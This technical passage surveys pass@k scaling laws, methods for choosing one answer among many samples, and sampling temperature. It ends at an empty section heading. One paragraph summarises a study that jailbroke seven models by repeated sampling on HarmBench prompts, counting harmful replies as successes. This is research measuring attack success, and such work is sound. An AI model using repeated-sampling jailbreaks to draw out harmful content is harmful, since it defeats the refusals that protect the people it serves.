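Papers use different letters and signs for the exponent in these results. Here, b is always positive, and the shortfall shrinks like k^(−b). Brown and colleagues include the minus sign in b, so their fitted −0.43 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH is 0.43 here.

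The first theorem starts from the density. If, for p near zero,

f(p) ≈ C · p^(b−1)

for some positive constants C and b, then for large k

1 − pass@k ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. For a given b it is just a constant.

The second theorem is the converse. If the shortfall is about A · k^(−b) for large k, the density near zero must be about [A/Γ(b)] · p^(b−1). This holds under mild conditions: the density must be continuous near zero without wild oscillations, and no share of the problems may have p = 0. Together, the theorems mean that a benchmark's shortfall shrinks as a power of k if and only if the density of its hardest problems follows a power of p, and that the exponent of k determines the exponent of p.

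*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation of the first theorem. For large k, only small values of p contribute to the shortfall, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). The shortfall is then about the integral of e^(−kp) · C · p^(b−1). Substituting z = kp turns this into C · k^(−b) times the integral of e^(−z) · z^(b−1), and that integral is the definition of Γ(b).

When b is small, a larger share of problems have success rates near zero. Under this density, the share of problems with a success rate below some small x is proportional to x^b. Lowering x tenfold cuts that share to a tenth when b = 1 but only to half when b = 0.3, so when b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the shortfall.

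The Beta distribution makes this concrete. It is a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1, with density proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1). Near p = 0 the second factor is close to 1, so b equals α and β plays no part in the exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues derive the shortfall in closed form:

1 − pass@k = [Γ(α + β) · Γ(β + k)] / [Γ(β) · Γ(α + β + k)] ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · k^(−α)

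With α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, pass@k is 30% at one attempt, then 62%, 81%, 90% and 95% at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. From ten attempts onwards, the gap to 100% about halves with every tenfold increase, as expected from the exponent.

If few problems have a success rate near zero, the shortfall shrinks much faster. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper that measures the variety of a model's outputs by how fast pass@k rises, proves one version of this. If the density near zero is at most a constant times exp(−c/p), the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as an exponential in the square root of k, which is faster than any power law. The worked example above is more extreme because no problem has a success rate below 0.00001. Its curve rises in a straight line against log k, and then the shortfall shrinks exponentially rather than as a power law, to 1.9% at 100,000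 attempts and less than a millionth at 1,000,000.

If all its problems are solvable, a real benchmark's shortfall must also end up falling exponentially. The number of problems is finite, so eventually only the hardest is left, and the shortfall then falls as (1 − p)^k for that problem. A power law can hold only while enough unsolved problems remain, at enough different levels of difficulty, to average over.

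### How well the data support this

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the account on two sets of results. The first was Brown and colleagues' data for seven Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. The second came from Hughes and colleagues (2024), who tried to jailbreak seven models, that is, to get them to comply with harmful requests. They made up to 10,000 attempts per prompt on 159 prompts from the HarmBench benchmark, and a harmful reply counted as a success.

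They plotted each problem separately and found that its failure rate fell exponentially in both sets. This check is weaker than it looks because they estimated each curve with Chen and colleagues' unbiased formula, which uses only the number of attempts and the number of successes. When k is much smaller than the number of attempts, the formula gives an almost exactly exponential curve, whatever order the successes came in.

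Better evidence that attempts are independent comes from Bay and Yearick, who used results from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems, with five separate sessions of 256 attempts at each problem. If something about a session made its attempts succeed or fail together, a problem's success rate would differ between sessions by more than chance allows. After subtracting the chance variation, Bay and Yearick estimated the correlation between attempts in the same session at 0.0007, where 0 means they are independent and 1 means they all succeed or all fail. This result covers one small model at one temperature, but there is little reason to expect correlation in other cases when the software draws new random numbers for each run.

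The test could have failed on the distribution of success rates, but in the MATH data and for six of the seven jailbroken models, that distribution had a tail towards zero that resembled a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose attack success rate had risen faster than any power law. Hughes and colleagues had jailbroken it on every prompt within the allowed number of attempts. The theorems predict this faster rise for a model without such a tail, so the exception also gives the theory some support.

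The tail is hard to measure, though, because 10,000 attempts per problem are too few to estimate a success rate below about one in 10,000. Schaeffer and colleagues knew how many problems fell below that rate but not their individual rates, so they fitted a smooth distribution that puts the right number of problems in that range. The jailbreaking data are even rougher, because Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking a prompt once an attack succeeded, which leaves few successes for estimating that prompt's success rate.

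The theorems explain how a slow average can come out of fast individual curves, but not why one simple formula should fit from the first attempt to the ten-thousandth. The fits use −log(pass@k) in place of the shortfall, and the two nearly agree when the shortfall is small (0.05 against 0.051) but not when it is large (0.9 against 2.3). For the smallest models, the formula does not fit very well. The fitted curve for Pythia-70M, the smallest, reaches only 26% at 10,000 attempts, far from the region the theorems describe. It also rises 18-fold between one attempt and ten, which is impossible because ten attempts can solve at most ten times as many problems as one. For Pythia-160M, the fitted curve gives 0.14% at one attempt, about half of what Brown and colleagues measured.

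Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why difficulty spreads out in this way. One is that the people who build benchmarks choose problems over a range of difficulty and leave out those that are far too easy or too hard. The other is that researchers are more likely to write about a tidy pattern than a messy one. If the first conjecture is right, the exponent depends as much on the benchmark as on the model, and a new benchmark with a different mix of problems could produce a very different curve.

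### What it costs to halve the shortfall

The regimes differ most clearly in how many attempts it takes to halve the shortfall, shown in the second column of this table.

| Situation | Attempts needed for the next halving |
|---|---|
| Every problem has p = 0.01 | 69 more, every time |
| Power law with b = 1 | 2 times as many |
| Power law with b = 0.35 | 7 times as many |
| Power law with b = 0.2 | 32 times as many |
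| Even logarithmic spread down to 0.00001, starting from 100 attempts | 24 times as many, then 5 or 6 times, then under 3 times |
| The same spread with 40% of problems unreachable | Impossible once the shortfall is below 80% |

For a power law, each halving requires 2^(1/b) times as many attempts. Bay and Yearick comment that with a thick tail, each halving takes as much sampling as all the sampling before it. That is exact for b = 1 but an underestimate for smaller b. With b = 0.35, each halving takes about six times as much sampling as all the sampling before it.

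With the even logarithmic spread, by contrast, each halving of the shortfall takes a smaller multiple of the attempts already made. Going from 100 attempts to 2,400, a 24-fold increase, halves the shortfall, and halving it again takes about 13,000 attempts in total, less than six times as many. A team that had seen only the first halving might wrongly conclude that the next was out of reach. The 13,000 figure holds only if no problem has a per-attempt success rate below 0.00001, and the results at 2,400 attempts don't show whether any do.

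### Levi's two models

Levi (2024) reached the Beta result before Schaeffer and colleagues, in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*. The paper models a system that has memorized the answer to every problem but sometimes fails to retrieve it, with a failure rate that varies across problems according to a Beta distribution. Because Levi applied the distribution to failure instead of success, his β is the exponent that this section writes as b. He also multiplied the curve by a ceiling, the highest pass@k the model can reach, to allow for unreachable problems.

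Fits to Brown and colleagues' curves gave an exponent of about 0.35 and values between 2 and 20 for the other parameter. These correspond to average failure rates of 85% to 98%, so most of the problems were hard for these models. In a small experiment testing whether an image generator could reproduce pictures from its training set, the curves followed the predicted form once rescaled to end at 1.

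Levi then derived a similar curve from nearly the opposite assumption. Every problem is equally hard, but the attempts are correlated, so that each new one adds less than the one before. In this version k attempts are worth only

k_eff = 1 + 1/2^κ + 1/3^κ + … + 1/k^κ

independent ones, where κ sets how quickly the value of further attempts fades. With κ = 1, 10,000 attempts count as 9.8. If a single attempt fails 70% of the time, the chance that all k fail is then 0.7 raised to the power k_eff, and this works out to a power law with b = 0.36. With κ = 2, no number of attempts ever counts as more than 1.65, and pass@k levels off at 44% although every problem is solvable.

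The varied-difficulty and correlated-attempts versions both fit Brown and colleagues' curves well, so a good fit to the average curve cannot show which mechanism produced it. The near-zero correlation that Bay and Yearick found favors varied difficulty. Levi presents the correlated version as an effective description, not as a claim about how the attempts behave.

His later model asks how training changes the exponent. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, treats each problem as a number to predict, and problems differ in how noisy the right answer is. At inference the model's prediction stays fixed, the computer draws k noisy versions of the right answer, and the problem counts as solved if any of them lands within a small distance of the prediction. (For a language model the outputs vary and the answer stays fixed. Levi argues that swapping the two changes the constants but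 not the exponent.)

On a very noisy problem the draws scatter widely, so each has a small chance of landing close. Levi chooses the distribution of noise so that the share of problems with a success rate below x is proportional to x^b. By the argument above, this gives a shortfall of k^(−b). The task determines the exponent b, and training cannot improve it.

A poorly trained model adds a second tail. Its predictions are off-center, so problems of moderate noise look very hard to it as well. The shortfall then has two terms:

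shortfall ≈ P · k^(−b) + Q · k^(−γ)

Here P and Q are positive numbers that don't depend on k, and γ is inversely proportional to the model's average squared error. For large k, the term with the smaller exponent dominates. Early in training, γ is small and the curve is shallow. As the error falls, γ grows and the curve steepens until γ passes b, after which the steepness stays constant. Levi concludes that compute should go to training until the exponent levels off, and then to more attempts.

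He tested the prediction in simulations and on two small real tasks. In one, a simple classifier learned from images whose human labelers had sometimes disagreed, and their disagreement was a proxy for noise. In the other, the language model Flan-T5-small learned to solve GSM8K problems from 10 to 6,309 solutions written by a larger model. In both tasks the exponent rose with the amount of training data and then leveled off.

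The theory covers a linear model that predicts a single number, which is much simpler than a frontier model. Levi only conjectures that the exponent grows with scale for language models in general. He also acknowledges that a stronger model may make a task simpler, which would change the limit.

Existing fits give mixed evidence on whether the exponent grows with model size. Across the seven Pythia models on MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues' exponent rises with every step up in size except for one near-tie, from 0.19 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.37 for the 12-billion-parameter one. A thinning tail would produce this pattern, though some of the small success rates on MATH reflect lucky guesses. On CodeContests, the two Llama 3 models have the same exponent, 0.11, and the larger one reaches a given success rate in fewer attempts.

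### Three shapes that look alike

These results leave three possible shapes for a pass@k curve: log-linear growth, a power-law approach to 100%, and a plateau below 100%. The shapes are easy to tell apart in theory but hard in practice, as the following three invented benchmarks show.

- **Log-linear:** success rates spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in 100 million to 1.
- **Power law:** success rates follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.08 and β = 1.4.
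- **Plateau:** 40% of problems are unreachable and the rest spread evenly from 0.00001 to 1, as in the earlier example.

| Attempts | Log-linear | Power law | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 15.9% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| 100 | 28.2% | 31.0% | 27.0% |
| 1,000 | 40.6% | 42.6% | 39.0% |
| 10,000 | 53.1% | 52.2% | 50.5% |
| 100,000 | 65.6% | 60.3% | 58.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 78.1% | 66.9% | 60.0% |
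| 100,000,000 | 98.8% | 77.1% | 60.0% |

Up to 10,000 attempts, the three curves stay within about four points of each other. A score near 30% on a 128-problem benchmark varies by about that much depending on which problems are included. An evaluator who stopped at 10,000 attempts could reasonably fit a straight line to any of the three curves, but only one of them stays straight beyond that point. At a million attempts, the curves are 18 points apart.

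Two benchmarks can have similar curves because k attempts reveal little about problems with success rates far below 1/k. If their distributions match above that level, their curves will be nearly the same up to k attempts, even if their harder problems differ. Levi points out that pass@k is a Laplace transform of the distribution of difficulty, so a perfectly known curve would reveal the whole distribution. But small errors in the curve can greatly change the recovered distribution, and a measured curve has errors and stops at some k. Methods for forecasting the curve therefore have to make an assumption about the tail.

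Of the three kinds of growth, only log-linear growth must eventually stop. Its slope is the share of problems in each tenfold range of difficulty, and those shares cannot add up to more than 100%. At 12.5 points per tenfold increase in attempts, the line can last for at most eight tenfold increases. For the same reason, problems cannot be spread evenly on a log scale all the way down to a success probability of zero, since that would require infinitely many ranges with equal shares. A straight line on such a plot therefore describes the middle of a curve and does not show what comes after it.

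Choosing between the other two depends on a few problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 126 of the 128 MATH problems within 10,000 attempts at each. If its success rate on each of the last two is one in 100,000, about half a million attempts at each would almost certainly solve both, and the curve would reach 100%. If its success rate on both is zero, the curve has already leveled off at 98.4%.

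## Experiments on choosing one answer from many

Without an answer key, someone with 10,000 attempts at a problem needs a way to choose one of them. Brown and colleagues tested selection methods on 128 MATH problems with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem raised pass@k from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest gain for any selection method was from 40.5% to 41.4%, or about one more correct answer.

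### Trained verifiers and majority vote

Both common ways of choosing an answer predate the large sampling experiments. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the GSM8K benchmark and a version of best-of-N in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained a GPT-3 model on the benchmark's 7,500 training problems and had it write 100 solutions to each. They marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, then trained a second model, the verifier, on the marked solutions to predict whether a solution is correct. For a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score.

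With enough training data, using a verifier to choose the answer raised accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy improved up to 400 attempts per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a wider search eventually turns up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and took this as a hint that the verifier relied on fairly coarse cues and did not check the reasoning closely.

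Majority vote needs no second model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, prompted models to write out their reasoning, made 40 attempts per question, extracted the final answer from each and returned the most frequent one. They reasoned that there are often several valid routes to the right answer, while mistaken routes are less likely to end at the same wrong one. These are their GSM8K results, compared with a single answer written by always taking the likeliest token:

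| Model | One answer | Vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20B) | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA (137B) | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM (540B) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each attempt's vote by the probability the model assigned to it, adjusted for length. PaLM then scored 74.1%, practically the same as with the plain vote, because it assigned similar probabilities to all its solutions, right or wrong.

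Voting requires an automatic way to check whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and hard for proofs or essays. AlphaCode's method of running the generated programs and grouping those with identical outputs is a form of voting.

### What selection recovered from 10,000 attempts

Brown and colleagues tested three methods of choosing an answer from the GSM8K and MATH attempts they had already collected from the two Llama 3 models. The methods were majority vote, best-of-N with ArmoRM-Llama3-8B (a reward model, trained to score answers by quality), and a vote weighted by each attempt's reward-model score. All three improved at first and leveled off at around 100 attempts.

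The rare correct answers could have been lucky guesses that followed nonsensical reasoning, which would have left a verifier with no way to tell right attempts from wrong ones. To check, Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the correct answer, three for each of 35 problems, and judged the reasoning.

| Share of attempts that are correct | Solutions read | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
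|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 15 | 11 | 1 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The three solutions missing from the top row belong to the problem with the wrong answer key. So even on GSM8K problems the model rarely solves, its correct answers mostly come with valid reasoning that a competent reader could recognize, though the methods tested did not.

The results are less encouraging on MATH, which has the widest gap, from 41% to 98%. On the problems that the models rarely solved, most of the correct answers checked in Brown's thesis lacked sound reasoning. Part of that gap therefore consists of answers that a careful verifier would rightly reject.

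### Why voting stops improving

As the number of attempts grows, the share of attempts giving each answer settles at the model's own probability of giving that answer. The vote therefore settles on whichever answer is most probable. Bay and Yearick turn this into a limit for a whole benchmark: with enough attempts, the accuracy of majority vote equals the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. The number of attempts does not appear in that limit. (The proof assumes that each problem has a single most common answer, with no exact ties.)

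Suppose a model gives the right answer to some problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, and spreads the remaining 35% over mistakes that never repeat. With ties broken at random, the vote does this:

| Attempts | At least one is right | Vote returns the right answer | Vote returns the common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| 10 | 97% | 42% | 58% |
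| 100 | over 99.9% | 27% | 73% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 2% | 98% |

Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 35%. Ten attempts almost always include the right answer, and voting among them does better than a single attempt because the other, scattered mistakes rarely win. In a small sample, the right answer often gets more votes than the most common wrong one by chance. As the sample grows, this becomes less likely, and with a large sample the vote returns the wrong answer nearly every time.

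A benchmark average combines such losses with gains on problems where the right answer is only narrowly the most common. The average may rise slightly, stay flat or fall, depending on whether right or wrong answers are more often narrowly ahead.

Bay and Yearick measured the limit on the Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct results they had used to test independence, with 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. At least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88% of problems, but the vote was right on only 45%. The vote's accuracy had stopped changing by about 64 attempts. On GSM8K, using Brown and colleagues' 10,000 attempts per problem, the vote reached 87% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 97% for the 70B model, while pass@k rounded to 100% for both.

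An answer can win with less than half the votes. The 1B model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the 500 MATH problems, but voting got 45% right. More than half of voting's successes therefore came on problems where most attempts failed but the wrong answers differed from one another. Wang and colleagues' intuition about scattered mistakes holds up, but not for every problem, and extra attempts don't help where it fails. Changing the answer distribution, for example with a different sampling temperature, could move the limit.

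### How accurate a verifier has to be

A verifier that judges each attempt separately can choose an answer that isn't the most common one. In principle, it can find one correct attempt among 10,000, but only if it almost never accepts a wrong one.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) sets up the arithmetic. Let p be the single-attempt success rate, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct attempt and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Each attempt is both correct and accepted with probability τp, and wrong but accepted with probability f(1 − p). If the system returns one of the accepted attempts at random, its accuracy with many attempts approaches

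τp / [τp + f(1 − p)]

With τ = 0.9, that gives:

| Single-attempt success rate | Limit if f = 5% | Limit if f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 89% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 67% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 47% |

A verifier that wrongly accepts 5% of bad attempts is good enough on problems the model often solves, but nearly useless on problems the model solves once in a hundred tries. Large numbers of attempts raise pass@k by adding these harder problems. Since the k-th attempt mostly helps on problems with success rates near 1/k, a verifier that wrongly accepts a fraction f of bad attempts can keep up with pass@k only until k reaches roughly 1/f, which is 20 attempts for f = 5%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves a related bound, that wrong acceptances lower the system's success rate by at most the number of attempts times the average f. Wrong acceptances therefore have little effect when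 there are few attempts, but they limit success when there are many.

Checking the same attempt several times with the same verifier helps less than the number of checks suggests, because the verdicts are not independent. If the verifier always misses a certain kind of mistake, repeated checks will miss it too.

### Why best-of-N can get worse

Accuracy levels off when a pass-or-fail verifier checks the attempts and one of the accepted attempts is chosen at random. Best-of-N can do worse, because it always takes the highest-scoring attempt, and in a large pool that may be one the scoring model badly misjudged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this effect. The experiments used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, so the researchers could compare its score with the score being maximized. Pushing the maximized score too high eventually lowered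 the gold-standard score, with both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. The effect was about as large for larger generating models as for smaller ones.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the process as a race between two maxima. Best-of-N succeeds when the top score among the correct attempts beats the top score among the wrong ones. Suppose scores follow bell curves, with averages μ_c for correct and μ_w for wrong attempts and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The highest of n draws from a bell curve lies roughly σ·√(2 log n) above its average. For small n the averages decide the race, and for large n the spreads do. If wrong attempts score lower on average but vary more, their maximum starts behind and catches up at about

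n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

In an invented scoring model, correct attempts have a mean score of μ_c = 1 with standard deviation σ_c = 1, wrong attempts have a mean score of μ_w = 0 with standard deviation σ_w = 1.5, and half of all attempts are correct.

| Attempts (N) | Accuracy of best-of-N |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 100 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 22% |

The formula gives n* = 7, but accuracy actually peaks near five attempts. By 100 attempts, picking an answer at random would be better than using the scoring model. The scoring model is the same throughout, and it ranks a correct attempt above a wrong one 71% of the time when given one of each. People usually judge such models by this kind of figure.

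Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score Brown and colleagues' attempts, 10,000 for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct attempts had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong attempts were often more spread out, so a wrong attempt could get the top score when there were many to choose from. In some settings, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of attempts grew.

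Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, came to a calmer view. They start from an exact identity. Rank a problem's attempts by score, let u run from 0 for the lowest rank to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the chance that an attempt at rank u is correct. Then

accuracy of best-of-N = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, with the integral running from u = 0 to u = 1.

The weight N · u^(N−1) concentrates near the top of the ranking as N grows, so at large N only the very top matters. At N = 64, about half of the weight lies above the 99th percentile. Accuracy can fall as N grows only if Q decreases somewhere, meaning that answers with higher scores are less often correct there. Applying any increasing function to the scores doesn't change the result.

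They also worked out which scoring errors make best-of-N less accurate as N grows. If a score equals true quality plus bell-shaped random noise, accuracy never falls. If the noise has heavy tails, meaning occasional enormous errors, accuracy eventually returns to that of a random choice. If the noise is bell-shaped but wider for bad answers, accuracy can fall below random, as in the example above.

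Gui and colleagues then used a public collection with 32 attempts per question and scores from 13 trained reward models on five tests, which gave 65 combinations. The top eighth of the ranking contained a smaller share of correct answers than the whole pool in only six combinations, all involving the programming benchmark MBPP+. Eurus-RM-7B performed best with two attempts and had lost 5.9 points by 32. Three other models gave worse results from the second attempt on, and the worst, InternLM2-7B, lost 17.1 points. In a separate test with 256 attempts per problem on MATH and GSM8K, they found no statistically supported decline when the scoring models received both question and answer.

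The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Gui and colleagues looked at pools of 32 and 256 attempts, and Yano and colleagues at pools of 10,000. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of the ranking has almost no effect until N approaches 1/δ, so a model that misjudges one attempt in a thousand will look fine at N = 32. At the budgets most people use, outright declines seem to be rare outside programming. At thousands of attempts they are a real risk, and a curve that rises at small N doesn't rule them out.

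A scoring rule can also avoid a decline and still choose poorly. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) reanalyzed the same collection with 14 scoring rules, including one that used only the answer's length. In 30 of 70 tests, best-of-32 did worse than always returning the attempt at one fixed position, such as the seventeenth. An attempt's position carries no information about its quality, but the comparison used the position that turned out best, which can add a few points to random choice. A good scoring model should still beat random choice by more than that.

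### Choosing N, or changing the rule

A user with some labeled problems can look for the turning point directly. Gui and colleagues split each test in half, used one half to decide whether the top of the ranking was bad and where to stop, and measured the result on the other half. Compared with always using 32 attempts, limiting N gained an average of 0.85 points over all 65 combinations and 9.2 points in the six bad cases. Their new statistic was about as good at predicting which cases would benefit as an ordinary measure, how often the scoring model ranks a right answer above a wrong one.

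Yano and colleagues' rule needs no labels. It fits two bell curves to the scores, treats the curve with the higher average as the correct attempts, and stops sampling once the number of attempts passes the estimated n*. With RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, the scoring model most prone to the problem, the rule beat ordinary best-of-N on the datasets where accuracy would have fallen, and used far fewer attempts. It brought no gain where accuracy was still rising. The rule also depends on correct attempts scoring higher on average, which isn't the case when a scoring model prefers wrong answers.

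Other work changes how the winner is chosen. Yu, Wu and Block, in *From Curiosity to Caution*, add pessimism to the selection. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, give a variant of best-of-N that, under their assumptions, provably avoids exploiting the scoring model's flaws. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, combine best-of-N with majority voting. They run best-of-N many times on resampled pools and return the answer that wins most often. A flawed scoring model may pick the correct answer in only, say, 40% of pools, but if its wrong picks differ from pool to pool, the correct answer can still win most often. Cobbe and colleagues did something similar in 2021, letting several of the top-ranked solutions vote.

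All of these limit the damage from a weak scoring model, but none lets it recognize a correct attempt that it scores badly, so closing most of the gap to pass@k takes a better verifier.

### Combining many weak verifiers

The strongest response to the plateau that Brown and colleagues found is *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025), which comes partly from the same laboratory. The paper introduces Weaver, a system that combines the judgments of 33 open models, some of them reward models and others ordinary language models prompted to act as judges.

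Simply averaging the scores works badly, since the 33 differ widely in quality and a few poor ones drag the average down. With plenty of labeled answers one could learn how much to trust each, but a user facing new questions rarely has them. Weaver estimates the trust from agreement instead. It turns every score into a yes or a no and discards the least informative verifiers. It then uses the fact that if two verifiers err independently, the rate at which both say yes depends only on their accuracies and on the overall share of correct attempts:

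P(both say yes) = P(correct) · a₁ · a₂ + P(wrong) · b₁ · b₂

Here a is the probability that a verifier accepts a correct attempt, and b is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The left side comes from counting, and a small labeled set, 1% of the questions, gives the share of correct attempts. With dozens of verifiers, there are hundreds of these equations, enough to solve for the unknown accuracies. Weaver then returns the attempt with the highest estimated probability of being correct.

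Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct make 100 attempts at each question in four tests: MATH500, the college-level part of MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The next table lists their averages beside the earlier voting results. The last column gives the share of the gap between single-attempt accuracy and pass@k that each selection method closes.

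| Selection method | Attempts | One attempt | Selected accuracy | Pass@k | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of Brown and colleagues' methods, 8B model, MATH | 10,000 | 27% | 41% | 98% | 20% |
| Majority vote, 1B model, MATH | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% | 30% |
| Majority vote, 8B model, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% | 43% |
| Majority vote, 70B model, four tests | 100 | 68.4% | 72.2% | 91.9% | 16% |
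| Top-rated single reward model, same attempts | 100 | 68.4% | 72.7% | 91.9% | 18% |
| Plain average of ten reward models, same attempts | 100 | 68.4% | 69.1% | 91.9% | 3% |
| Weaver, same attempts | 100 | 68.4% | 87.7% | 91.9% | 82% |

On GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the four, majority vote scored 47.4% and Weaver scored 72.1%, while a perfect verifier would have scored 81.0%. Weaver's average is a point above that of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, given one attempt. Weaver's accuracy kept improving as the number of attempts rose towards 1,000, whereas voting leveled off after a few. The plateau therefore depends on the selection method.

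The 82% needs some qualification. Three of the four tests are multiple choice, where picking an attempt is close to answering the question afresh from a short list of options. The 33 other models bring knowledge that the generating model may lack, so part of the gain probably comes from asking more models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried fitting separate weights for easy and hard questions, but they sorted the questions by the ratio of correct to incorrect attempts, which can't be observed without an answer key. Weaver had trouble on AIMO 2024, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, because so few attempts were correct, as the arithmetic of wrong acceptances would suggest. Adding verifiers also brought diminishing returns, since the models tend to make the same mistakes on hard questions, while the method assumes that their errors are independent.

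Weaver also takes a lot of compute, because every attempt has to go through dozens of models, many of them as large as the one that wrote it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a single small model, with about 400 million parameters, to imitate the combined verdicts, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's performance. They report that this cuts verification compute by 99.97%, but their totals for each question's 100 attempts, 35.35 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations) for Weaver and 1.01 for the small model, give a reduction of 97%.

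A verifier trained for one kind of task can also reduce the number of attempts. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tests a verifier that estimates the probability that an attempt is correct and stops at the first attempt above a threshold. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, this method used about two attempts per puzzle and beat majority vote with any number of attempts, even when the vote could stop early once one answer was far enough ahead. It also scored 6 to 13 points higher than returning the first short solution. Countdown is a favorable case because simple arithmetic shows whether a proposed solution works.

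### Proof checkers

Formal proof is the one setting where selected accuracy equals pass@k, as it does on MiniF2F-MATH. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so f is effectively zero and one valid proof is enough, even among thousands of failures.

Many problems are hard to put into a form that a proof checker such as Lean can verify. Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out that Lean cannot process every mathematical proof, and most questions people ask are not mathematical. Brown and colleagues suggest having a model translate informal mathematics into Lean so that Lean can check it. A translation error could then go unnoticed, because Lean will accept a correct proof of a statement that doesn't match the original question. Unit tests are more widely available, but some wrong programs pass them, so pass@k on coding tasks overstates a user's chance of getting a correct program even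 when there are tests to run.

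## Temperature experiments: reliability per attempt against variety across attempts

Sampling temperature affects which attempts a selection method can choose from. Raising it shifts probability from a model's common answers to its rare ones. This makes each attempt less reliable on problems the model usually solves, because most of its common answers are right. On problems it rarely solves, the common answers are wrong, and a higher temperature can make the right one more likely.

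Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, derives this for an idealized model that draws a whole answer at once, with probability proportional to exp(score / t). If p is the chance of a correct answer, then

rate of change of log p with temperature = (average score of all answers − average score of correct answers) / t²

A higher temperature therefore helps only while the correct answers score below the average score. In the earlier example of the Australian capital, a higher temperature made Canberra more likely because Canberra scores 1 and the average score at temperature 1 is 1.58.

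### An example with two problems

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. At a low temperature, the model's per-attempt success rates on them are 0.9 and 0.001. At a high temperature, they are 0.6 and 0.05.

| Attempts (k) | Pass@k, low temperature | Pass@k, high temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 47% |
| 3 | 50% | 54% |
| 10 | 50% | 70% |
| 50 | 52% | 96% |

At the low temperature, the model solves the easy problem almost at once and then gains almost nothing from more attempts. At the high temperature, it needs about five attempts to have a 99% chance of solving the easy problem, but further attempts keep raising its chance of solving the hard one.

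For any one problem, the best temperature is the same for one attempt as for a thousand, because 1 − (1 − p)^k is largest when p is largest, a point that Jeong credits to Slocum and colleagues. The common explanation that more attempts reward variety is therefore a bit loose. Changing k changes how much each problem matters, since a small change in a problem's success rate changes its pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. Both problems count equally with one attempt, but with ten attempts at the high temperature, the hard problem counts about 2,400 times as much as the easy one.

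The best temperature doesn't have to rise with the number of attempts, k. Jeong gives a made-up benchmark in which a fifth of the problems have a success rate of 0.7 − 0.6t and the rest 0.2 + 0.6t, for temperatures t between 0 and 1. The best temperature is 1 with a single attempt, about 0.72 with three, and it falls towards 0.42 as k grows. At temperature 1, the smaller group has a success rate of only 0.1, against 0.8 for the rest, so at large k most of the remaining failures come from the smaller group, and lowering the temperature reduces them. Jeong proves that the best temperature never falls with k if raising the temperature always does proportionally more for problems with lower success rates and each pass@k curve has a single peak in temperature. Real models might break either condition, so experiments are needed to show how their best temperature changes with k.

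### Why a very high temperature produces nonsense

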